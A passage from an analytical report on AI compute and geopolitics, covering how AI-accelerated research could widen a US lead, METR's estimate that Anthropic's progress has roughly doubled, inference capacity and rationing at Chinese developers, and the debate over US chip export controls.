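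A lead of six to seven months is long enough to protect the most important systems of organizations that hurry, but far too short to protect everyone. If the American discoveries date from the autumn, a rival that far behind would find the same weaknesses in the spring or early summer of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching to new cryptography at about that time, and to have switched their critical systems earlier. Most other organizations will probably still be using the old cryptography, since even these two companies had planned to take several years.

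The rival can still strengthen its own defenses, because the post-quantum standards are public and any country can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Until it does, it has to assume that the United States may be able to read its traffic or forge its signatures. There is no public evidence that the United States has used the findings in this way.

A rival that discovers a weakness in encryption months late could still read the messages it has already intercepted and stored. It would lose only the value of secrets that went stale in the meantime, so a late discovery can be almost as good as an early one. Although protecting new messages is a contest, reading old ones is a threshold use, because a rival doesn't have to be first to benefit.

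The discoveries also show how narrow a lead at the frontier can be, because two companies made them separately within months of each other. Neither has said how much compute it used, so the case shows the value of having frontier models, but not how many chips a country needs to make such a discovery.

### How AI research could make a lead grow

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much AI has to help researchers before overall progress doubles. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better methods, and their logarithmic growth rates add up.

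Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add another factor of ten. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.6 and 2.3, which add up to 3.9. To double the total to 7.8 without faster growth in compute, methods would have to contribute 6.2 instead of 2.3, so researchers would have to improve them about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, both inputs are equally important:

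pace of discovery ∝ √(research labor × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, finding better methods 2.7 times as fast takes about seven (2.7²) times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of roughly four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the help they get from AI at around twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, which is worth much more than giving each of them nine colleagues.

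By the same formula, automation could make a lead in compute more valuable. With human researchers, 3.5 times the compute for experiments gives about 1.9 times the pace of research, as Parrack estimated. If AI does the research, extra chips also supply extra labor. Both terms under the square root then grow 3.5-fold, and so does the pace. The real gain would be smaller, because copies of a model working in parallel interfere with each other's work, but it should still exceed 1.9.

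If each improvement in AI multiplies research effort by e and makes the next improvement of the same size h times harder, then each improvement takes h/e times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up further only if e is greater than h.

Suppose that h is 1.5 and the first improvement takes six months. If each improvement quadruples AI labor while compute for experiments stays fixed, e is 2, the square root of 4. The second improvement then takes 4.5 months, the third 3.4 and the fourth 2.5. If AI labor grows by only 44% each time, e is 1.2 and each improvement takes 25% longer than the last. For each case, the table shows the number of improvements made by a leader and by a follower that starts six months later and uses the same methods.

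| Month | Leader, e = 2 | Follower, e = 2 | Leader, e = 1.2 | Follower, e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With e = 2, the follower is always six months behind, but the leader's advantage grows from one improvement to four because improvements come faster and faster. Under the formula, infinitely many improvements would occur within 24 months, so some factor it omits would have to slow progress before then. With e = 1.2, the follower is never more than one improvement behind.

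### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

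The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

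METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers told METR of early signs that it might soon.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of this because Anthropic redacted the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public figures cover tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of them. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been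 too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to tests than its rivals do.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI has found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, which fits this explanation.

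If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up was a single step that other developers can repeat, and it provides little evidence about AI building better AI. METR's remark about late 2025 is consistent with this explanation of how the acceleration began. The explanation doesn't account for METR's judgment that AI is the main reason progress is still fast, but METR's reasons for that judgment are redacted.

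Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, essentially to double the earlier pace. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Cotra did not work on, also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

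### Forecasts of full automation

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with the world's best human team. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

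Several methods give central dates for the superhuman researcher that range from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extends the recent pace of progress without further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027. The methods are less independent than they seem, since most rely on data from Anthropic.

The forecasts also changed very quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in expectations. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7 times by November, which the group now infers from METR's report. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure later raised to about 75%. But Lifland and colleagues now put the speed-up from AI five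 months ahead of that scenario. Since one new report shifted the forecasts this far, they could shift back just as easily.

### Why the lead might not grow

Experiments may hold research back, because ideas have to be tested on chips and training runs take time, however many ideas AI produces. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that better algorithms come from investment in compute, which rules out runaway progress from software alone in their model. METR's finding that progress doubled without faster growth in training compute counts against the strictest versions of this view.

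Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the same conclusion but thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later. Labor might double the pace once and then add little, because researchers would already have got all they could from their chips. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, so a lab that can't build bigger clusters wouldn't find them. This kind of bottleneck would slow the leader's acceleration but make a country's stock of chips more important, because the lab with the most compute for experiments would run short last.

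Discoveries also leak. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that it worries about leaks too. A leak would help a follower catch up in methods within months, but it wouldn't supply the chips to run as many AI researchers as the leader.

Finally, the returns to research effort may diminish faster than AI can add effort (h exceeds e). AI labor then has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is mild evidence against an early slowdown, though it covers a short period and Anthropic redacted the details.

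### How to recognize a compounding lead

If a lead compounded, followers would need more and more time to match the leader's current models. In the next table, both developers start out gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the recent pace of the frontier, and the leader is six months, or 7 points, ahead. The table shows where they would stand a year after the leader had the chance to double its pace.

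| What happens | Gap after a year | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 7 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| The leader doubles its pace, and the follower does so six months later | 14 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 21 points | 9 months | 18 months |

The second row shows what nostalgebraist's explanation implies if followers also get the benefits of reinforcement learning. The gap stops growing once they do. The last row is the worrying one for followers, because catching up would take three times as long as before. Yet the backward-looking lag in the third column would rise only from six months to nine, and most published lags are of this kind. The forward-looking lag in the last column is a better guide, preferably measured on tests with secret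 questions and no ceiling.

A lead can grow for reasons other than compounding, such as a better supply of chips. The sign of AI improving AI would be progress at the leading lab that kept getting faster while its compute grew at the usual rate. A single jump from reinforcement learning would still be a good explanation if Anthropic's scores kept rising steadily at twice the old pace in 2027, but not if they rose at three or four times the old pace.

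Published scores don't yet show followers falling steadily further behind, but they cover only released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. The companies also made their discoveries in cryptography with models that outsiders couldn't test, so a lead could already be compounding inside a lab before public scores showed it.

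## If good models are cheap, does a country still need its own compute?

A country needs compute to use AI widely even if its models are free, but it doesn't always have to own that compute. Open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. When a product gets cheaper, people usually want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper models would probably raise demand for compute, just as cheap printers raise ink sales. If good models become cheap everywhere, a country's compute ranking may come to reflect how much AI it can use rather than how good its AI is.

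*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between having AI agents at all, having good ones and having many. Open-weight models even out access and quality but not quantity. According to the paper, quantity is likely to matter because an owner can hand goals to many agents at once, and those agents may compete directly with other people's. RAND compares chips to production lines. A company with one line can still make a flagship product as good as its rival's, but it can't make many, and each one costs more.

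### The same model on unequal hardware

A model answers a request in two stages. It reads the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. Memory speed therefore often limits the writing stage.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both stages to estimate how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It calibrates the estimate against 111 test runs on real hardware. Each system is a rack of 72 chips, and Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks by the end of 2025. With requests typical of coding agents (25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens), all the racks together could generate about 6 billion output tokens a second, or 125,000 per rack.

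Suppose country A has 1,000 such racks, country B has 100, and both run this model around the clock. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million written tokens per day.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per day | 10.8 trillion | 1.08 trillion |
| People who could use AI as heavily as Meta's employees | 10.8 million | 1.08 million |
| Jobs of 100,000 tokens per day | 108 million | 10.8 million |
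| Tokens per job if each country does 10.8 million jobs | 1 million | 100,000 |

Country A can do ten times as many jobs or spend ten times as many tokens on each. The extra reasoning might quadruple the odds of a right answer, as it did on OpenAI's early math chart, or add almost nothing, as in McFadyen and colleagues' medical test.

Country A also can't simply let each agent think ten times as long in one stretch, because the record that the chips have to fetch grows as the text gets longer. When each request has 128,000 tokens to read, Epoch AI's estimate for all the racks drops from 6 billion tokens a second to 500 million. Country A might do better to have the model make ten separate attempts at each job, but that helps only if a person or a program can identify the right one.

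### When ten times the capacity is worth little

Doing ten times as many jobs creates ten times as much value only if the last job is as valuable as the first. Suppose each country does its most valuable jobs first, and the value of the nth job is proportional to n^(−s). If s is 0, all jobs are worth the same. If s is 0.5, the hundredth job is worth a tenth as much as the first, and if s is 1, it is worth a hundredth as much.

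| Value of further jobs | Country A's total value compared with B's |
|---|---|
| All equal (s = 0) | 10 times |
| Falls slowly (s = 0.5) | 3.2 times |
| Falls quickly (s = 1) | 1.14 times |
| Only 5 million jobs a day are worth doing | Equal |

RAND is right that a tenfold compute advantage means ten times as many "AI workers", but the United States gets ten times the benefit only in the top row. Nobody has measured s for a whole economy, and it probably differs a lot between uses. For example, a tax office has a fixed number of returns to check, while a drug company can always test another molecule, though it presumably starts with the most promising ones.

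Better models can also increase a country's need for compute, because they can do new kinds of work. A country with enough chips for chatbots may run short once its companies want agents that run all day.

The difference in capacity also matters less if country B can rent. If it rents 900 racks abroad, it can do everything that country A can, though it has to pay rent, and country A's advantage shrinks to whatever profit its companies make from renting out racks. That works as long as somebody has spare racks and is willing and allowed to rent them out.

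### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Spare computing capacity may become hard to find. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of a fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but expects the pace to slow. Meanwhile, the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates similar growth across all providers.

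Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. The racks in its supply estimate, which held about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens a second if requests were short, but only 500 million if they were very long.

With the 25,000-token requests in the worked example, supply was 6 billion tokens a second. If demand were 200 million tokens a second, and supply and demand kept growing at Epoch AI's rates, demand would overtake supply in a little over three years. If demand were 4 billion, it would take between four and five months. The estimate suggests that a shortage is plausible, but it can't show when one would begin.

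These growth rates are a flawed basis for predicting a shortage. Google and Exponential View count tokens that companies have already processed, so the chips to produce them must have been available. Usage can grow faster than capacity only while companies fill idle chips, take chips away from other work, serve smaller models or run their models more efficiently. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens.

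Falling prices suggest that much of the growth in AI use may need few extra chips. The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If users wanted ten times as many tokens each year but never asked for better answers, their total bill would shrink by about a quarter annually. Their need for compute would shrink less, because some of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and perhaps thinner profit margins. A lasting compute shortage therefore depends on users moving to better models and longer tasks, as many are doing.

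If compute runs short, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller ones, which will keep improving. A country with few chips would still have AI for ordinary work, but it would pay more for long agent tasks, where the best models have their largest lead.

### Rationing at Chinese developers

Several leading Chinese developers have had trouble serving their users in 2026. In July, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand had nearly reached its capacity, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found the model noticeably slower than its top American rivals. Turning away paying customers is strong evidence that Moonshot was short of computing power, at least for those weeks.

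The evidence from October is more ambiguous. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), a commentary on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, describes customers who paid 199 yuan a month and neared their limit after a few complex tasks. One developer calculated from 49 requests that an old 699-yuan subscription had bought 1.94 times as much usage as a new one. Yet Moonshot had just cut the price it charges software developers from 100 to 68 yuan per million output tokens. A company very short of chips would have little reason to do that, unless the new model was cheaper to run or Moonshot preferred customers who pay by the token.

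DeepSeek began limiting its free chatbot in November and told users that it lacked computing power. Some users reached a daily limit in less than two hours, and DeepSeek capped each text input at about 40,000 characters, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that the chatbot would read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. Any company might ration a free product, but some users said they would gladly pay for a subscription, which DeepSeek didn't offer.

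Shortages also occur outside China. Anthropic, which has far more compute than any of these companies, has also reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. Rationing shows that demand exceeds supply at the current price, which can happen even to a developer with plenty of chips if it releases a popular model.

Shortages haven't stopped Chinese usage from growing either. Huxiu puts it at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times the December 2025 figure. That is about 5.8 billion a second, more than the 5 billion that Epoch AI had cited for the entire world in May, so the two counts probably don't include the same things. Still, the growth suggests that a country with a small share of the world's chips can use AI on a large scale, although Chinese developers don't have enough capacity to give everyone long agent jobs on their best models.

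### Cheaper models, electricity and people

The choice of model can matter more than a tenfold difference in chips. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips could therefore run three to six times as many DeepSeek agents as the rival could run Fable agents. Having more agents would be an advantage for work such as processing invoices, but it wouldn't help much with a long software project that none of them could finish.

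These headcounts are rough. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks AI can already perform, though its range runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. Stewart says it is an open question whether there would be demand for so many agents.

Some AI doesn't need a data center, because small models run on consumer graphics cards. National compute totals leave out these cards, so they understate what countries with many ordinary computers can do. A home graphics card is enough for one person's questions, but not for a company that wants to run thousands of agents.

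Chips can also sit unused for lack of electricity or a building. In *What if we run out of capacity?*, Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the risk of having chips in stock that the company can't plug in. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai lists power, land and supply chains among the constraints that worry him. A country that buys chips faster than it builds power lines will rise in the ranking without being able to use more AI.

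In many organizations, people are probably a tighter limit on AI use than chips. Stevens found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, even though chips work just as well then. Companies need usable records and staff who can connect a model to them, check its work and keep the system running, and a hospital with none of these would gain little from extra chips.

### Owning compute and having access to it

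A company can get a great deal of compute by renting. OpenAI rents most of its compute, and by the end of 2025 it was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, a share similar to all of China's, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Its cloud providers wanted its business, and no government was trying to stop them from supplying it.

Chinese companies are in a different position, because the American rule of November 2026 targets the computing power they rent abroad. Morrison Foerster expl
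ains that data centers already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future chip exports. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies are also clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long used to build their models.

The threshold for a license is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation. By Epoch AI's hardware figures, one GB200 rack comes to 2.88 million, so just over four racks reach the threshold. At the rates in the worked example, those racks could serve about 15,000 users at once at 35 tokens a second, which would be enough for a small company but not for Moonshot.

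Owning chips doesn't guarantee control over them. The American rule still applies after a foreign buyer takes delivery, so a data center in Malaysia may need a license to switch its own chips to serving a Chinese customer. A country that wants to escape such rules has to make its own chips, which is much harder than buying them. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, but Huxiu points out that Chinese chipmakers are still short of manufacturing capacity, memory and packaging.

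Access to a downloaded model is more secure than access to a rented one because no foreign company can take back the weights. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own chips can keep using it if its suppliers cut it off, at least until the chips wear out. A country that pays to use a model hosted by an American lab could lose both the model and the compute at once.

A country might be reasonably safe without owning all the compute it uses. Suppose it normally uses 1,000 racks, owns 100 of them and loses access to the other 900 in a dispute. If it moves its most valuable jobs to its own racks, it keeps 88% of the benefit when the value of further jobs falls quickly (s = 1), 32% when the value falls slowly (s = 0.5), and 10% when all jobs are worth the same.

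## What follows for export controls and national AI strategies?

Chip controls can probably delay a rival by several months to a year in most uses of AI. They can delay it for longer only in work where a more capable model is always worth having. People who disagree about the controls often accept the same facts about chips but make different assumptions about how much extra compute improves AI and which uses of it create the most economic value.

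### Why Washington chose chips

The export controls were originally based on the expectation that scaling would keep improving AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that the 2022 rules came about because the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many researchers at the time believed that progress depended mainly on training bigger models with more data and compute.

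*The LLM Mirage* (2026) explains why compute stayed at the center of policy. Scaling laws made the results of a bigger budget fairly predictable. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, argued that chips gave the United States a more durable advantage than data or algorithms, because few places make them and a government can block their export. Compute is also practical to regulate, because officials can write a performance limit into a rule, license shipments and audit data centers. *The LLM Mirage* objects that officials came to treat compute as a measure of how dangerous a use of AI is. The objection is fair for good-enough models, because a small model that exploits known software flaws can do harm on hardware that no rule covers.

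### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is a Hopper chip, one generation behind the Blackwell chips that American companies were buying. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials would now judge each license application for such chips separately, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

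Under the strict conditions described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and guard against misuse by customers, including through remote access. According to Brookings, sales to China also could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and the US government would collect 25% of the price.

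Few chips shipped at first, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first deliveries in August. Each company still had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

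Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of about $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sales would equal about 3% of the 2.7 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for China. The licenses could have allowed far more, but the actual sales can't have changed the compute ranking much.

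### Where the rules stand

As of December 5, 2026, the rules differ according to how a Chinese company tries to get compute.

| Route | American rule | What Congress may add |
|---|---|---|
| Import Blackwell-class chips | Barred in practice | A ban by law for at least 18 months |
| Import H200s or weaker chips | Case-by-case licenses, though Nvidia has stopped selling | A 30-day window to block licenses for advanced chips |
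| Put chips in its own data center abroad | License required | Location tracking or inventory checks |
| Rent a large amount of compute abroad | License required since November 19 | Remote-access limits written into law |
| Make chips at home | Limits on foreign chipmaking equipment | Tighter limits on sales and servicing |

The third row's requirement, that a company headquartered in China needs a license wherever its data center is located, dates from November 2023. BIS restated it in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

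BIS intends the rule on renting to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models as well as training them, according to the background section of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's summary mentions only training. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which BIS does not regard as the same kind of threat.

The last column of the table depends on three bills that are not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The leaders still needed only the approval of Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he endorsed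 the measures on December 3.

The administration is divided. The Commerce Department's BIS normally drafts chip rules and asks other departments for comments, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, concluded that the White House had forced the rule on a reluctant Commerce Department. A divided administration could loosen its rules again, which is one reason supporters of the controls want them written into law.

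### Loosening the controls because scaling has stalled

The Brookings article defends the H200 decision with an argument about diminishing returns. According to the article, scaling seemed to have "hit a wall" and language models were turning into commodities, so strict controls would protect a lead of little value while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leaving it to Chinese suppliers. By the same argument, a blockade of a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage if superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) were close and only the best chips could produce it.

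The argument holds only if AI progress is hitting a wall, and recent evidence counts heavily against that. Brookings published the argument on February 26, 2026. According to OpenAI's figures, the loss of its models began falling seven times as fast that same month. METR now finds that the length of tasks AI can do is doubling about every 3.6 months. Neither finding proves that superintelligence is near.

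Part of the case against export controls holds even if returns to scale are not diminishing. Chinese developers built strong models under the controls, and Brookings says that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. But even if returns are diminishing, the case is weaker than it looks, because when every country has much the same model, the number of copies each can run depends on its chips. Selling H200s to China would therefore still have increased what its companies and army could do with AI.

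### Narrowing the controls because good enough wins

*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay by Alvin Graylin for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, disputes the belief that whoever builds human-level AI first will gain a lasting advantage. Graylin is a technology executive who spent 35 years building businesses in China. He argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals copy what they see, citing the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years. Chinese models come within a few percent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the price. Once good models are cheap and plentiful, the country that uses them most widely gains the most.

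Graylin would therefore narrow the controls to military uses and to threats such as biological, nuclear and cyber weapons. He concedes that wider controls might allow more time for defenses and alliances if war broke out.

His military argument is more original. Armed forces can't use a model until somebody has tested and certified it, which can take the Pentagon over 12 months for the most sensitive work. Graylin cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for operations against Iran. If American forces get models a year after release, a rival whose models trail by six months but who approves them in three would field the equivalent of nine-month-old American models, putting it three months ahead. Slow certification can therefore waste a lead, though not every use has to wait for it. Anthropic and OpenAI took their discoveries in cryptography to the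 government while the models behind them were still unreleased.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, published on Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note that China's lag in AI shrank over the three years that Washington tightened its chip controls. They conclude that denying China chips failed, and may have sped up its progress by forcing its developers to economize.

The controls may have had an effect even though the lag shrank, because without them it might have closed altogether. Chinese developers kept getting American chips. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell systems, possibly in data centers abroad. If those developers needed the chips to keep up, their success is evidence that the controls were poorly enforced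 and that compute matters. Graylin's estimate of a two- to three-month lag is also at the low end of the published range, and tests with secret questions give much longer lags.

Graylin and Rosenwasser see Beijing's reluctance to import H200s as proof that China isn't racing to build human-level AI, since a country in that race would take the better chip. But Beijing may be reluctant because every H200 that a Chinese company buys is an order that Huawei doesn't get. It may be accepting weaker models now so that China has its own supply of compute later, which would mean it considers compute important. The August arrangement fits this explanation, because it kept most of the chips out of the mainland without stopping Chinese companies from using them elsewhere.

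If the good-enough premise fails, narrow controls become riskier. The best models would do most of the valuable work, as they do on Amazon's very long tasks, and a rival could buy the compute to build its own by stating a civilian purpose. Inspectors would have trouble verifying that purpose, since the same chips can train models for hospitals or for hackers.

### Keeping the lead

Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the Biden administration introduced the controls, called the H200 decision "nuts", but his considered view is more conditional. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) describe eight possible futures, which differ in whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The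 table shows what they would expect of chip controls in three cases where superintelligence is within reach and China is racing. Copying is hard in the first case and easy in the other two, which are versions of the same future.

| How easily can China catch up? | Chip controls |
|---|---|
| With difficulty | As strict as Washington can enforce, at every layer of the supply chain |
| Easily, because it has its own compute | Essentially useless |
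| Easily, through theft, distillation or the spread of methods | Less compelling, but still useful for buying time |

The evidence on lags fits the last row best. Chinese developers catch up in months, with help from distillation and published research, but China is far from having its own supply of compute. Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If China did develop its own supply, the second row would apply, and the United States would have given up the Chinese market without gaining anything.

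Sullivan and Feldman also consider futures in which AI stays "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress eventually hits limits and is uneven across tasks. Even in these futures, they favor heavy investment, though not at emergency levels, if catching up is hard and China is racing. They advise assigning probabilities to the futures instead of choosing one. This is sensible, but their eight futures leave out a possibility that matters to the good-enough argument, which is that AI could progress quickly and still add little for most buyers.

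Another article in Foreign Affairs calls compute the most significant American advantage, ahead of the models themselves, because it lets American companies train larger models and afford to answer their customers' requests. The second reason is stronger because it would hold even if larger training runs stopped being worthwhile. It would fail only if running models became so cheap that nobody was short of capacity, and the rationing at Chinese developers suggests that this won't happen soon.

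People who hold these views think the controls' main fault has been their gaps. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of protecting loopholes for China while claiming to want to win.

### Delay or lasting denial?

Fogelson and colleagues offer a way to decide part of this dispute. They argue that controls can only delay a rival on bounded measures, which have a ceiling, provided the rival's chips and methods keep improving at some steady rate. On unbounded measures, such as the length of task a model can do, controls can maintain a gap for as long as they remain in place.

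Suppose two countries start with the same effective compute. The leader's grows 15-fold a year, while export controls limit the rival's growth to tenfold. The rival then takes about 1.18 times as long as the leader to reach any given level (ln(15) / ln(10)). The last column of the table uses the scaling law alone, as in the earlier comparison of large and small developers.

| Years since the controls began | Wait until the rival reaches the leader's present level | Leader's task length relative to the rival's |
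|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 1.06 times |
| 5 | 11 months | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 21 months | 1.9 times |

The rival eventually gets every ability the leader has, but each new one takes longer to arrive than the one before. For sorting invoices, the wait hardly matters, since even 11 months is only about 9% of ten years' use. The last column is more relevant for a company that wants to hand over the longest possible project, or a government competing with the other side, and it shows that the rival never catches up while the controls hold.

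In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the United States has 3 to 17 times as much total compute as China. If the ratio were the same for training compute, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year in both countries, China's best models would be 5 to 13 months behind America's. Strict enforcement of export controls and slow Chinese production would together add about eight months to the lag. Those months could be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself, and they would give defenders more time to repair their systems, but they would make only a modest difference to most of the economy.

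The same range of outcomes would change the number of copies of a model that China could run by a factor of nearly six. Controls therefore limit how widely a rival uses AI more than how good its models are. This complicates the case for officials who defend controls as a way to slow training. It also complicates the case for critics who say that adoption matters most, because that would make chips for running models worth denying too.

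### What the delay costs

Export controls cost American companies sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to Technopolis News. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that waiting orders for its newer chips would protect the company's total revenue. As long as buyers elsewhere will take every chip Nvidia can make, refusing Chinese customers costs it little, but the loss will grow if supply catches up with demand.

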